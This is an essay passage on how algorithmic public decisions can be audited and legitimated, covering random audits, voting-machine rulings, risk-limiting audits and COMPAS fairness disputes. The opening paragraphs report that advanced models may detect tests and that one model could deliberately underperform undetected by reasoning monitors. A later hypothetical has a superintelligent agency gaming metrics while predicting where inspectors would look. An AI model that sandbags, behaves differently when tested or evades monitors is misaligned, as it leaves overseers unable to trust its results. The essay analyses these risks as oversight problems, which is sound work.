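Volkswagen's engineers meant to deceive the testers, but developers worry that recent AI models could mislead testers without anyone intending it. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, recent models can detect an evaluation and adjust their behaviour. A statistician could assess COMPAS if its owner were forced to disclose how it works, but even full access to an advanced model and its training records would not solve this problem. The paper's broader claim, that disclosure helps less as systems become more capable than their overseers, is one author's hypothesis based on six cases.

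Developers have often tried to catch misbehaviour by monitoring the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, reports that this is harder with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol. In adversarial tests, Astra could deliberately underperform without being detected. OpenAI adds that the evidence comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra is less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions overall. It still concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning.

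In a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks, Astra also received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Astra may well have behaved better, but a monitor that missed half of Astra's misbehaviour could have produced the same result. To tell which happened, OpenAI would need to know how much misbehaviour its monitors miss in ordinary use, as well as how much they miss when OpenAI has told the model to hide it.

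A simple model that scores application forms is unlikely to detect that it is being tested unless someone builds it to. An agency has more reason to worry if it lets an advanced general-purpose model read medical letters and decide claims by itself.

### Audits as ritual

Michael Power, a British professor of accounting, argued more generally in *The Audit Society* (1997) that audits had spread through British public life without much evidence that they worked, and that many had become rituals. Auditors often checked an organisation's systems for controlling its work without looking at the work itself. Organisations learned to produce whatever auditors could easily check. When audits failed to prevent a scandal, people usually demanded more audits.

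An auditor of the benefits agency might likewise confirm each year that it has a fairness policy, a risk register and a committee that meets every quarter, and issue a certificate without reopening a single refused claim. Brundage and colleagues also fear that AI auditing could become a "checkbox exercise", and one of their remedies is a body that audits the auditors. Such a body could remove bad auditors, but Power's complaint would apply to it too if it only checked that the auditors had followed their procedures.

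A better reply to Power is to check live decisions at random after the agency has made them. The agency would commit to its decisions each day. At the end of the month, a public draw would select some of them, and inspectors would decide those claims again, contacting the claimants where necessary. They would then publish how often they disagreed with the model.

This would make it much harder to stage good results for the inspectors. The agency could not prepare the chosen files, because it would not know which they were. Nor could the model behave well only during tests, since any decision might later become part of one. Kroll and colleagues similarly note that people who evade tax cannot know whether or when to prepare for a random audit. They add that nobody with an interest in the result should be able to control or predict the draw. One solution is for several parties who distrust one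 another to combine their random numbers, which makes the result unpredictable as long as at least one of them chose honestly.

These checks come too late for a claimant who has already fallen behind on her rent, and a sample of 2,995 would include only about 3% of the people wronged by the model's errors. They also work only where inspectors can establish the right answer afterwards, and it is easier to establish whether a contribution record was missing than whether someone with chronic pain could have held a job. The monthly draw would become another ritual if nobody acted when the error rate rose. Parliament could prevent this by deciding in advance what the agency must do at each error rate.

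### What remains of the inspection view

The inspection view depends on two premises, one of which is that inspectors can establish how well a system decides. This is true only in a limited sense. Inspectors can show that errors were rarer than a given rate, but only for the kinds of error and groups of people they could sample, and under a standard that others may reject.

The other premise is that deciding well gives the operator a right to decide. More inspection does not support this premise, because even a perfect result would prove only that the operator's decisions were accurate.

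## Who must be able to check

Suppose the inspectors find that the benefits model is accurate, but the minister keeps secret both their report and the order that put the model into service. The claimant gets a correct decision from an agency with a lawful mandate, but nobody outside the ministry can establish either fact. Lazar thinks that such secrecy damages the agency's authority itself. Under his publicity requirement, reasonably competent members of the political community must be able to determine that those with power over them hold and use it rightly.

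### The secret state and the litter constables

Lazar begins by imagining a state that does good things with its power but whose citizens cannot find out whether it follows proper procedures or has any right to rule. He considers it almost true by definition that such a state lacks legitimacy and authority. Someone who judges governments by their results will not find this obvious, so Lazar's supporting arguments matter a great deal.

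One argument concerns equality. An agency has power over a claimant, but citizens together have power over the agency if they can hold it to rules and replace the people who break them, which they cannot do without knowing how it acts. Lazar adds that a relationship consists partly of how the people in it understand it, so someone who cannot tell whether others treat her as an equal does not have an equal relationship with them. This goes too far as a claim about single decisions, since a claimant does not lose her equal status when her letter gets lost in the post. It is more convincing as a claim about an institution that permanently hides its conduct from everyone it governs.

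Lazar also compares authorisation with consent. Both permit someone to do what would otherwise be wrong. People who authorise a secret power do not know what they have agreed to. Third parties may also need to know about the agreement. If a neighbour sees a man driving off in your car while you are abroad, she has reason to stop him unless he can show that you lent it to him, perhaps by producing the keys. People can withdraw their agreement only if they know whether it is still in force.

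In Lazar's main example, a town's residents decide to appoint 1,000 special litter constables. A computer picks them at random, notifies them directly and keeps no record. The next day, one of them tells you to pick up litter you did not drop. A real constable's order would give you some reason to obey, but this one cannot prove he is one, and nobody else can confirm it. Lazar concludes that the town tried to give the constables authority and failed.

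One could object that the constables have authority and merely lack proof, like a ticket inspector who has left her badge at home. But the inspector's employer could vouch for her by phone, whereas nobody could ever tell the constables from impostors. Suppose, though, that a clerk found a list of their names a week later. Many people would then say that the constables were genuine all along, which counts against Lazar's claim that authority consists partly in other people's knowledge of it. But passers-by would still have had no good reason to obey them during that week.

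If Lazar is right, a vote cannot give anyone effective authority unless people can later check whom it authorised and to do what, so consent and inspection are not simply rivals. The inspection he has in mind differs from rechecking a sample of claims. Inspectors who found no errors in 299 claims would not learn that a contractor had written the rule on missing medical records. To discover that, someone would have to trace the rule back to the person who chose it and ask who had authorised her. In Australia's Robodebt scandal, which Lazar mentions, an automated system sent thousands of people demands to repay benefits. An explanation of its decisions revealed that it averaged people's incomes, a rule he says it should not have applied.

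Critics reply that accuracy matters more than explanation when the stakes are high. Most patients would choose a drug that works for unknown reasons over a less effective one that doctors understand. Lazar answers that doctors can test a drug in controlled trials, and that patients have good grounds to trust a doctor whose interests match their own. These conditions often don't hold when institutions use AI to exercise power. The benefits agency meets them only in part. Inspectors can recheck many of its decisions, but the agency saves money whenever it wrongly refuses someone.

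He also compares a community that relies on opaque systems to a person who makes every decision by horoscope and happens to do well. That person is less self-determining than someone who makes the same choices and understands why they are right. The comparison is a little unfair, because a tested model's record gives people a reason to follow it and a lucky horoscope does not. But people could not tell from that record which value judgements the model was making in their name.

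### Seeing equal treatment

Thomas Christiano reaches a similar conclusion from the idea that a just society advances everyone's interests equally. In his view, institutions must treat people as equals, and people must be able to see that they do. He thinks seeing it matters because people disagree about justice, make mistakes and tend to misread the interests of those unlike themselves. A claimant who knows that this is true of officials too has little reason to take their fairness on trust.

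Christiano's standard is that a person with normal faculties could see the equal treatment with reasonable effort. This does not require the state to open every file. For instance, a court may hear a child's case in private if that serves the child's interests and the public knows the rules the court follows.

Political theorists have used his account to set three conditions for machine learning in public decisions. The decisions must serve the aims of the democratic lawmaker, they must rest on reasons that connect those aims with the facts of the case, and the people subject to them must have access to those reasons. An accurate model could meet the first condition and still fail the others. Police may fine a driver because they measured her speed, but not because she drives a sports car, even if driving one is correlated with speeding. A model that refuses a claimant because her file resembles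 those of people whom caseworkers refused is uncomfortably close to fining a driver for having a sports car.

A strict reading of these conditions would rule out most machine learning in government, and the same theorists relax them. They accept an opaque model if officials publicly give reasons for introducing it and people rather than machines handle appeals. They also see no loss where a model takes over a step that nobody used to explain, such as matching a driver's face to the photograph on her licence.

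The relaxed version is workable, but it may give up too much of what Christiano wanted. A public debate about buying the model would show the claimant that parliament had considered people like her, but not that the model treats her like other claimants with the same illness. For that she would need information about the model's results, such as error rates for different groups, which an agency can publish without making the model easier to understand.

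### Human officials' hidden reasons

Human caseworkers are opaque too. A caseworker who rejects a claim and writes that the medical evidence was too old may really have rejected it because he disliked the claimant's tone on the phone, and he may not know this. If authority requires officials to reveal their true reasons, perhaps no official has ever had authority.

Lazar thinks this view of human reasoning is too bleak, but his better reply is that publicity does not require knowing what an official was thinking. An institution can show which procedure it followed, what evidence it used, what rationale it gave, whether it treated like cases alike and who had authorised the decision. The claimant can check the date on her medical report against the rules to see whether the report was too old, whatever the caseworker was feeling.

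Lazar accepts that an agency using a model could in principle explain its decisions in the same way. It could do better in one respect, because engineers can run the model again with only the claimant's age or sex changed, whereas a caseworker cannot decide the same claim twice without remembering the first time. The model's disadvantage is that it can be obscure in several ways at once. Its supplier may keep it secret, its internal calculations may mean little even to specialists, and the officials who rely on it may not know what it can do. Any of these might be tolerable alone, but together they can leave nobody at the agency able to say which rule the model applied.

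### Voting machines in Germany

Elections are a hard test for the publicity requirement, because parliament, the minister and the agency all depend on them for their authority. In Germany's 2005 federal election, about two million people in five states voted on computers made by the Dutch company Nedap. The machines stored the votes only electronically. Germany's national metrology institute had examined sample machines, but the interior ministry refused to release the test reports, citing Nedap's company secrets.

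After two complainants challenged the election, the German Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the Second Senate of 3 March 2009* (2009; 2 BvC 3/07 and 2 BvC 4/07) found the use of the voting machines unconstitutional. The court required that citizens be able to check the essential steps of voting and counting reliably and without expert knowledge. A voter could see on the display that the machine had registered a vote, but not whether it had stored the vote she cast. Polling staff could compare the number of votes with the number of voters, which would reveal a missing vote but not one that the machine had moved to another party.

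The court reasoned that official testing could not make up for this, because only interested specialists can evaluate the tests, which also take place long before anyone votes. It said the same about publishing test reports or even the source code. It was particularly worried about scale, since one faulty program can affect every machine that uses it, whereas someone falsifying many paper ballots has to do a lot of work and will probably get caught.

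The court did not ban voting computers. A machine could print a paper record for the voter to check and the polling station to keep, or scan a ballot that she had marked herself. But in practice the judgment ended Germany's use of electronic voting, according to *The Constitutionality of Electronic Voting in Germany*, published by the US-based National Democratic Institute. The last Bundestag election in which local authorities could use voting machines was in 2005, according to the federal returning officer's page *Voting machines*.

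The court also let the 2005 result stand. It saw no sign that the machines had malfunctioned or been manipulated, and it gave more weight to preserving an elected parliament. This is hard to reconcile with Lazar's constables. If a grant of authority fails whenever people cannot verify it, those two million votes authorised nobody. But Lazar also says that legitimacy and authority come in degrees, which would make the voters' grant defective but not void. This more flexible reading seems right. If the benefits agency turned out to have hidden its model's rules, it would have to stop using the model, but it would not follow that every past decision had been worthless.

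### Software independence

Three years before the judgment, the American computer scientists Rivest and Wack (2006), in *On the notion of “software independence” in voting systems*, proposed a technical standard with much the same purpose. They call a voting system software-independent if no fault or alteration in its software, even an unnoticed one, can make the result wrong without leaving a way to find out. The software may still contain faults, as long as people can discover a wrong result without examining the code.

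A touchscreen voting machine that keeps only electronic records fails the test of software independence. One that also prints a paper record for the voter to check passes, because officials can compare the paper records with the electronic total. If the law also lets officials use the paper as the official ballot, they can correct a wrong result without holding the election again. Rivest and Wack call this strong software independence. Under the weak form, officials can detect the error but cannot correct it without a new election.

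They do not think certification is an adequate substitute. It can help ensure that a machine runs the approved program, but the approved program may be wrong. They mention a system that officials expected to hold 10,000 votes but that held only 3,000. It lost 4,400 votes, and part of the election had to be rerun. Testing other machines on election day would probably not have exposed the problem, because few testers would have cast enough votes to fill one.

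Some voting systems use cryptography instead of relying on paper alone. In many of them, a voter who checks has at least a 50% chance of noticing that the machine has misrepresented her vote. If a machine altered ten votes and all ten voters checked, the chance that none of them would notice is at most 1 in 1,024. It is unclear whether this would satisfy the German Federal Constitutional Court, since the judges left open which other technologies might be acceptable. Rivest and Wack think people can become comfortable with methods they do not fully understand, as they have with secure websites, but being comfortable with a system does not make someone able to check it. Some voters cannot make even the simplest check unaided. A blind voter, for example, may need software to read her paper record aloud.

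The same test is useful for the benefits agency. If the agency keeps the claimant's original letters, and a caseworker can decide her claim from them without the model, an error by the model leaves evidence. If the model summarises each letter and the agency destroys the original, nobody can discover what the summary left out unless the claimant kept copies, and she would need to know in advance that they might matter.

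### How many ballots to check

A paper record protects an election only if someone checks it. Counting every ballot by hand is expensive, so the statistician Philip Stark developed risk-limiting audits, which stop early when a random sample gives strong enough evidence that the announced result is right. Lindeman and Stark (2012) define the risk limit as the largest chance that the audit will stop short of a full hand count when the announced result is wrong. With a limit of 10%, a wrong result has at least a 90% chance of leading to a full hand count, which corrects it.

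Suppose the machines report that a candidate won 60% of the valid votes. The auditors subtract a small allowance, say one percentage point, and start with a score of 1. They draw ballots at random and multiply the score by 2 × 0.59 = 1.18 for each vote for the winner, and by 2 × 0.41 = 0.82 for each vote for anyone else. If the score passes 9.9, they stop and confirm the result. If it falls below 0.011, they count everything by hand.

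If the race were really a tie, the two multipliers would be equally likely. Their average is 1, so the score would not tend to rise, and it would pass 9.9 by luck in only about one audit in ten, or even less often if the reported winner had lost. If he really did win 60% of the vote, the audit needs about 120 ballots on average, compared with 480 if he won 55% and 3,860 if he won 52%. In a two-candidate race, those shares are margins of 20, 10 and 4 percentage points.

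The number of ballots auditors must examine depends little on the size of the electorate. In 2008, Californians cast 13.7 million ballots, and Barack Obama won the state with 61.1% of the vote. Lindeman and Stark calculate that auditors could have confirmed his win by examining about 97 ballots. Where a system also records how it read each ballot, auditors can compare those readings with the paper. If 10,000 people vote and the winner leads by 500, checking 96 ballots and finding no discrepancy is enough at the same risk limit.

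These samples are small because the audit checks only who won. It could confirm the right winner even if the machines had misread a few hundred ballots, whereas each claim the benefits model wrongly refuses harms a particular person. Election officials can also fall back on a full hand count. The agency's equivalent would be to decide all 100,000 claims again, which would take 100 caseworkers a year.

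Lindeman and Stark point out that observers can check the calculations with pencil and paper. An ordinary citizen could watch officials draw the ballots and read the votes, then do the multiplication herself. She would probably have to take a statistician's word that 9.9 is the right threshold, but the reasoning is public, and the losing candidate can hire his own statistician to look for a mistake. None of this helps if officials have lost or altered ballots, and Lindeman and Stark warn that an audit "might be mere theater" without convincing evidence that the paper trail is intact.

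### Checking by proxy

The German judges did not let experts check the election on citizens' behalf, but Lazar would often let representatives do the checking. In his example, an army that uses AI against an enemy should explain its decisions in a secure setting to people the public has entrusted with oversight, because explaining them publicly would help the enemy.

These positions are compatible, because elections are a special case. Citizens can reasonably let a parliamentary committee inspect the army or the benefits agency if they know that they really elected the parliament. If they also had to rely on officials to confirm the election, they would be trusting people whose authority depended on its being valid. So it makes sense to require that ordinary citizens be able to check the count, and to let experts do more of the checking elsewhere.

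Checking by experts still needs safeguards that non-experts can follow. A claimant who knows no statistics can find out who appointed the inspectors, whether the agency could dismiss them and whether they published bad results as well as good ones. A disability charity might also choose its own expert. If that expert and the agency's examined the same sample and agreed, their agreement would be good evidence even for someone who could not follow either report.

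Using one AI system to check another still depends on software being correct. Rivest and Wack advised against verifying a voting machine's records with a second machine from a different company for this reason, and because a rule requiring separate suppliers would be hard to enforce. AI judges also tend to make the same mistakes as one another.

AI can still be very useful for finding errors. If a second model reports that the first one overlooked a doctor's letter of 3 May, a caseworker can open the file and read the letter. If it reports that 100,000 decisions contain no errors, nobody can confirm this without redoing much of the work. An agency could therefore use AI checkers to choose cases for people to review, in addition to a random sample, but it should not treat the absence of reported errors as proof that the remaining decisions are correct.

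### Rulers whom nobody can follow

All these arrangements depend on some person being able to do the checking. Rost argues that theories of government have always relied on "cognitive comparability", a rough similarity of understanding between rulers and ruled, and that theorists have never examined it because it has always existed. If rulers must justify their power with reasons that citizens can assess, citizens must be able to follow those reasons. To contest a ruler's decisions, they must be able to recognise an arbitrary one. Even in Raz's theory, where people need not follow an authority's reasoning, they must judge whether they do better by obeying it.

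Rost distinguishes opacity from incomprehensibility. COMPAS is opaque because its owner keeps it secret, and a 200-page court judgment may be hard to read, but a diligent person with full access could understand either. A superintelligent system might reason in ways that no human could follow even with full access. Better tools for examining AI may remove opacity, but they would not make such reasoning comprehensible.

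He also thinks the usual checks would fail together. If a central bank explains itself badly, legislators can still question its governor and eventually replace him. With a superintelligent authority, he argues, explanation, questioning and sanctions would all weaken, because each depends on overseers' ability to judge the authority's performance for themselves.

This is a serious worry, but Rost probably overstates how closely the public's understanding has to match the ruler's. Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Someone who could never solve a difficult sudoku can check a completed one in a minute. Rost suggests that a superintelligent system would lose its advantage if it had to reason in ways that people can follow, but it might find a policy by incomprehensible means and then defend it with an argument that people can test. Most voters cannot follow monetary economics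 either, and they rely on legislators who have economists on their staff. Government needs someone answerable to the public who can assess the ruler's decisions, and this requires less than an understanding similar to the ruler's.

Track records are harder to defend. People have to choose the measures of success, and Rost argues that a vastly more capable system might be the only one able to tell whether those measures still captured what people valued. Suppose such a system ran the benefits agency and improved its speed and accuracy by quietly discouraging people with complicated cases from applying. Inspectors who sampled its decisions would find nothing wrong, because the people who were discouraged never received a decision. A human agency could do the same, but a charity that met those people might expose it. The charity would be much less likely to expose a system that could predict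 where it would look.

Rost considers the objection that his conclusion is circular because he applies tests from democratic theory to something he has defined as beyond human understanding. He replies that the tests give mixed results for existing institutions, so he has not rigged them. Those results show that the tests distinguish between human institutions, but not that a superintelligent one could ever pass. He also replies, more persuasively, that anyone who defends rule by such a system must say what would replace public reasons and contestation, which he thinks nobody has yet worked out.

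He suggests that several superintelligent systems with different goals might check one another. This could prevent a single failure from bringing down everything, but citizens would still need a way to tell honest disagreement between the systems from collusion. He also proposes confining such a system to areas where people can judge the outcome, which is easier to put into practice. The benefits agency could let it search for missing contribution records, because a clerk can confirm each one it finds, but should not let it decide how much support disabled people deserve.

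## Disagreement about the standard of inspection

Even if everyone can check the benefits model, they may not agree on what they have found. Suppose two inspectors redo the same 1,000 refusals. One takes "unable to work" to mean unable to do any paid job, and finds 30 wrong refusals. The other also counts people who could manage only two mornings a week for an unusually patient employer, and finds 110. Neither has misread a file. If they redo 10,000 refusals, each will have a more precise estimate of the error rate, but the two estimates will probably remain about as far apart.

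Some errors are undisputed, such as refusing a living claimant because the agency's records list her as dead. But the inspection view needs a standard for every decision it is supposed to justify. Where reasonable people dispute the standard, someone has to explain why the inspectors' choice binds those who would have chosen another.

### Why reasonable people disagree

John Rawls thought that people would go on disagreeing about important moral and political questions even if none of them were stupid or selfish. He called the reasons for this the burdens of judgment. The evidence is complex and often conflicting. People who agree on what matters still weigh it differently, partly because of their experience. Many concepts, such as "unable to work", are vague in borderline cases. A nurse who has spent years with patients in chronic pain and a manager who has twice caught employees faking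 an injury may judge the same file differently without either being at fault.

A reasonable person, in Rawls's sense, accepts this and proposes only rules she would be willing to live under. Under his liberal principle of legitimacy, as Stone and Mittelstadt put it, power is legitimate only if its holders exercise it under a constitution whose essentials no reasonable person would reject. Citizens must be able to defend those essentials with public reasons, which appeal to common sense and uncontroversial science. A reason that depends on one religion or on a complete philosophy of life is not public.

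The principle applies to constitutional essentials, such as basic rights and the rule of law, and Rawls did not expect everyone to accept each statute made under them. A claimant who thinks the benefits act is mean-spirited can still be bound by it.

David Estlund's qualified acceptability requirement holds that nobody has authority over another person without a justification that every qualified point of view could accept. "Qualified" excludes mad or vicious views but includes many mistaken ones. An inspector with the correct standard may therefore still fail the requirement, because some qualified people could not accept the justification for using it. Estlund thinks democracy can meet the requirement, because qualified people could agree that a fair vote after open debate tends to do better than chance, even if they could never agree on which of them are wise.

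Estlund accepts that the requirement must itself be one that no qualified person could reject, and he counts people as qualified only if they recognise one another's power to reject a justification. This looks circular, though any theory that lets only some people's objections defeat a justification has to say whose. The larger difficulty is deciding how many people to count as qualified, since hardly any standard will survive if nearly everyone is qualified, and every standard will survive if only people who think like the inspectors are.

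### Two groups and one risk tool

Good standards can conflict even when every term is precise, so the inspectors could still disagree if parliament amended the act to define "unable to work" more clearly. The best-known example of such a conflict comes from tools that predict whether a criminal defendant will offend again.

Suppose such a tool scores 1,000 people from group A, of whom 500 will reoffend, and 1,000 from group B, of whom 200 will. In group A it flags 400 people who will reoffend and 100 who will not. In group B it flags 160 who will and 40 who will not. A flag is right 80% of the time in both groups (400 out of 500, and 160 out of 200), so a judge can rely on it equally in either group. But among people who will not reoffend, the tool flags 20% in group A (100 out of 500) and only 5% in group B (40 out of 800).

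An inspector will pass the tool if the standard is that flagged people are equally likely to reoffend in both groups, but will fail it if the standard is that people who would not reoffend are equally likely to be flagged. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, calls the first standard predictive parity and treats the second as half of error rate balance. The other half requires the tool to miss the same share of reoffenders in each group, which it does, at 20%.

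She connects these quantities in one formula:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless people whom the tool flags. The base rate (p) is the share of the group who will reoffend. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flags that are correct. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of reoffenders whom the tool misses.

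The formula follows from counting. In a group of N people, pN will reoffend, and the tool correctly flags (1 − FNR) × pN of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV) / PPV wrong ones, which is one wrong flag for every four correct ones if 80% of flags are correct. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the number of people who will not reoffend, (1 − p)N, gives the false positive rate. The rate is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 20%, for group A and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 5%, for group B.

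If the positive predictive value (PPV) and false negative rate (FNR) are the same in both groups but the reoffending rate (p) is not, the false positive rates have to differ. An engineer could equalise them by flagging another 120 harmless people in group B, but then only half the flags there would be correct. She could instead flag just 125 people in group A, 100 of them correctly. This would keep 80% of the flags correct and lower the false positive rate to 5%, but the tool would miss 400 of group A's 500 reoffenders.

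A more accurate tool would reduce the gap but not eliminate it. If, in each group, 95% of flags were right and the tool still missed 20% of reoffenders, it would flag about 4.2% of the harmless people in group A and 1.1% in group B. Harmless people in group A would still be four times as likely to be flagged as those in group B. The conflict disappears only if the groups reoffend at the same rate or the flags are never wrong.

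Chouldechova also shows how the gap affects sentences under a simple policy in which people with a flag serve three years and everyone else serves one. Harmless people would then serve 1.4 years on average in group A and 1.1 in group B. If a flag leads to drug treatment instead of a longer sentence, the people the tool missed may have the most to complain about. So the choice of standard depends partly on what officials do with the score, which inspectors cannot learn from the scores alone.

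### Two inspections of COMPAS

Something very like this happened with COMPAS, the risk software owned by Northpointe. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how reporters at the American news organisation obtained two years of scores from the sheriff of Broward County, Florida, and matched them with public criminal records. COMPAS scores people from 1 to 10. The reporters counted any score above 4 as a flag and a new arrest within two years as reoffending. They had enough information to check the scores of 7,214 defendants, and their results for black and white defendants were as follows.

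| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share who reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| Share of non-reoffenders with a flag | 45% | 23% |
| Share of reoffenders without a flag | 28% | 48% |
| Share of flags that were right | 63% | 59% |

*Machine Bias*, a 2016 ProPublica news story, called the software biased against black people on the basis of the two middle rows. It reported that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely to be flagged as white defendants who did not, while white reoffenders were more likely than black reoffenders to go unflagged.

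Northpointe analysed ProPublica's data and "unequivocally rejects" the finding of racial bias, according to *Response to ProPublica*, published by equivant, the firm that now sells the software. Northpointe's standard was predictive parity, the last row of the table, on which the two groups differ by only four percentage points. A third team, Flores and colleagues, found that a given score went with the same likelihood of reoffending in both groups.

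Northpointe's obvious interest in its own verdict does not explain the disagreement, because both sides used the same data and the figures that favour Northpointe are in ProPublica's own table. Some critics thought ProPublica had set the threshold for flagging defendants too low. Chouldechova found that a higher threshold still left a large imbalance in the error rates, and that with base rates of 51% and 39%, some imbalance was unavoidable at any threshold where COMPAS satisfied predictive parity.

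This result does not completely clear COMPAS, though it is sometimes taken to. With ProPublica's figures, the formula gives a false positive rate for black defendants about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants from the difference in base rates alone. The actual ratio was 1.9. Most of the rest arose because COMPAS flagged 72% of black reoffenders and only 52% of white ones. That difference could itself come from applying one cut-off to two groups whose scores were spread differently, with white defendants' scores bunched at the low end. Still, someone who accepts the mathematics can reasonably ask whether another tool would have done better.

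The base rates can also be disputed, because they are based on arrests rather than crimes. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 people in each of two neighbourhoods commit another crime, and the police catch 75% of the offenders in one and 50% in the other. The records will show reoffending rates of 30% and 20%, although the true rate is 40% in both. Inspectors who rely on those records will mistake the difference in policing for a difference in conduct.

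People also disagree about whether a risk tool should consider a defendant's sex. ProPublica estimated that 61% of men whom COMPAS rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 48% of women, so the label exaggerated women's risk relative to men's. A tool has to consider sex for the label to mean the same for both, but some people think a court should never do that.

### Eric Loomis's sentence

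Eric Loomis was one of those who objected. Prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, charged him in 2013 in connection with a drive-by shooting. He denied involvement, and according to MPR News' *Wisconsin Supreme Court allows offender risk test that considers gender* (2016) he eventually pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and no contest to stealing a car. The judge said that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community, and sent him to prison. Loomis argued that using the score violated his right to due process, partly because the software took his sex into account.

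The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against Loomis in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) and allowed judges to keep using COMPAS within limits. ABA Journal's *Judges can consider predictive data on risk of reoffending in limited circumstances* reports that a judge may weigh the score as one factor in decisions such as whether to divert someone from prison or what conditions to attach to probation. The score may not determine whether an offender goes to prison or for how long. The court also required that scores come with warnings about the tool's limitations. Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* (2016) notes that the ruling cited ProPublica's investigation. As equivant's *Wisconsin vs. Loomis* explains, Loomis's sentence stood because the trial judge had said that other factors independently supported it.

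The court did not decide which standard of fairness the software had to meet. The limits it set were sensible, but a judge who has been warned about the scores still does not know how far to discount an 8, and it is hard to know when one factor among several has determined a sentence. *Machine Bias* describes an earlier Wisconsin case in which a score probably added six months to a sentence. Paul Zilly had stolen a lawnmower and some tools, and the prosecutor recommended a year in county jail. After seeing Zilly's scores, Judge James Babler rejected the plea deal and gave him two years in prison. Babler later reduced this to 18 months, and said he would probably have given that originally if he had not seen the score.

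### Whether public reason can choose

The philosopher and computer scientist Reuben Binns proposed in 2018 that public reason could help resolve such disputes. He argued that when an organisation and the person subject to its decision have different values, the organisation should justify its system by standards that all reasonable people could accept. He suggested that this might be "a constraint on the legitimate exercise of decision-making power in general". By this standard, the benefits agency could not defend a harsh rule on depression by saying that despair is a sin, because a reasonable claimant need not share that belief.

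Stone and Mittelstadt object that public reason is too abstract to serve as the standard. Rawls wanted public reasons to be complete, meaning that people could answer most questions using those reasons alone. He thought this was possible for constitutional essentials but much harder for detailed policy. Anyone who designs or buys a decision system must settle many details, such as how much risk is acceptable and what counts as an equitable distribution of outcomes. Reasonable people will disagree about these details, so Stone and Mittelstadt conclude that the answers must rest partly on private values.

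They illustrate this with the trade-off between false positives and false negatives. Reducing false positives keeps harmless people out of jail, and reducing false negatives protects the public from people who will offend again, but with a given tool, reducing one usually increases the other. (Stone and Mittelstadt's sentence about this appears to swap the two terms, though their argument does not depend on it.)

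Even if the tool were perfectly calibrated, people who weigh its errors differently could want to jail very different numbers of defendants. Suppose that jailing a harmless person is k times as bad as releasing someone who reoffends. If the chance that a defendant will reoffend is p, jailing him is the lesser evil when p is greater than k / (1 + k). Someone who thinks the two errors equally bad would jail people whose risk is above 50%. The old legal maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer suggests a k of 10 and a cut-off of about 91%, though it is about convictions and may not carry over to predictions. But Chouldechova cites estimates that a missed reoffender is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as bad as a wrong flag, which imply cut-offs of about 28% and 6%.

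Stone and Mittelstadt allow two exceptions. The first is for technical systems that are part of society's basic structure, where public reasons should be more complete. The philosopher Iason Gabriel has argued that some systems now are. The second is for members of a single profession, who may share enough beliefs to settle details that the general public could not. The first exception may cover COMPAS, which informs decisions about who goes to jail, but it does not help much because both sides in the COMPAS dispute already gave public reasons. "A flag should mean the same thing whoever you are" and "harmless people should run the same risk whoever they are" both appeal to equality, and a reasonable person can accept either without adopting a strange philosophy.

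The objection therefore succeeds against anyone who expects public reason to yield a single standard. It is weaker against Binns, who called public reason a constraint, because a constraint can be useful without settling on one standard. For example, public reason would rule out a tool that counted wrong flags only when they fell on taxpayers, but it would leave several decent standards, and some other procedure would have to be used to choose between them.

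### Models with their own standards

Engel's trolley experiment suggested that an agency using a general-purpose language model may also get its supplier's moral standard. Claude answered two versions of the problem differently from Gemini, Llama and Mistral. In one, the question is whether an onlooker should push a heavy man off a footbridge to stop the trolley. The other is set in a hospital, where saving five patients requires the death of a sixth who would otherwise survive. Engel attributes such differences to what developers do after collecting the training data, including using human feedback that they do not publish and adding "guardrails" against uses they disapprove of.

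He tried to change the models' answers with three instructions. One told them to reason deontologically, which means treating some acts as wrong however much good they do. Another told them to follow utilitarianism, which looks only at the total good, and a third asked for a balance between the two. Gemini's answers were easy to change, Llama's were hard to change, and Mistral's were in between. It was difficult to get Claude to accept a utilitarian decision.

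These results suggest that choosing a standard and telling the system to apply it may not settle disagreement in practice. If parliament decided that doubtful cases should go in the claimant's favour, and the agency added this to the model's instructions, some models might comply while others decided cases much as before. An agency that uses one model to grade another's decisions could have the same problem.

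Engel also concludes, more encouragingly, that experiments can reveal a model's hidden moral position. An agency could give a model 200 invented borderline claims, with and without parliament's instruction, and count how many answers changed. Inspectors would be well suited to this work because measuring whether a model follows a norm that somebody else chose does not require them to claim that the norm is right.

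### Can such systems be neutral?

An agency might prefer a neutral system. Lazar (2024), in *Governing the Algorithmic City*, distinguishes two kinds of neutrality. Outcome neutrality would require a rule to affect every way of life equally, which he thinks is unattainable. Justificatory neutrality requires only that rulers justify their rules on grounds that people can broadly accept, and he thinks this is worth aiming for. A law against assault can meet this requirement because almost everyone accepts the limit it sets, and within that limit people can live as Catholics or hedonists without the state favoring either.

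Lazar gives three reasons why this is harder, though not impossible, for those who govern through algorithms. First, they have far more decisions to make. A state can let people speak and then stay out of the way, but a social media company has to decide whose posts appear first, which promotes some at the expense of others. Second, they lack the law's option of permitting something without endorsing it. The law permits whatever it does not mention, but users of a platform can do only what its designers have made possible, so the designers share responsibility for what they enable. Third, Lazar thinks that platforms reliably become toxic when they try leaving people alone.

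His cases are platforms and generative AI. The first reason applies neatly to risk tools, because somebody has to decide what the tool predicts, where the cut-off lies and which groups to compare, and keeping the supplier's default settings is also a decision. The other two reasons fit less well, because a court can do without the tool.

Deciding bail without the tool would not be neutral either. Every judge who refuses bail has some idea of how much risk is too much, which probably varies a good deal between courtrooms, and nobody has to state it as a number. A tool with a cut-off of 28% at least gives people a number to argue about, which is an advantage if they are allowed to change it.

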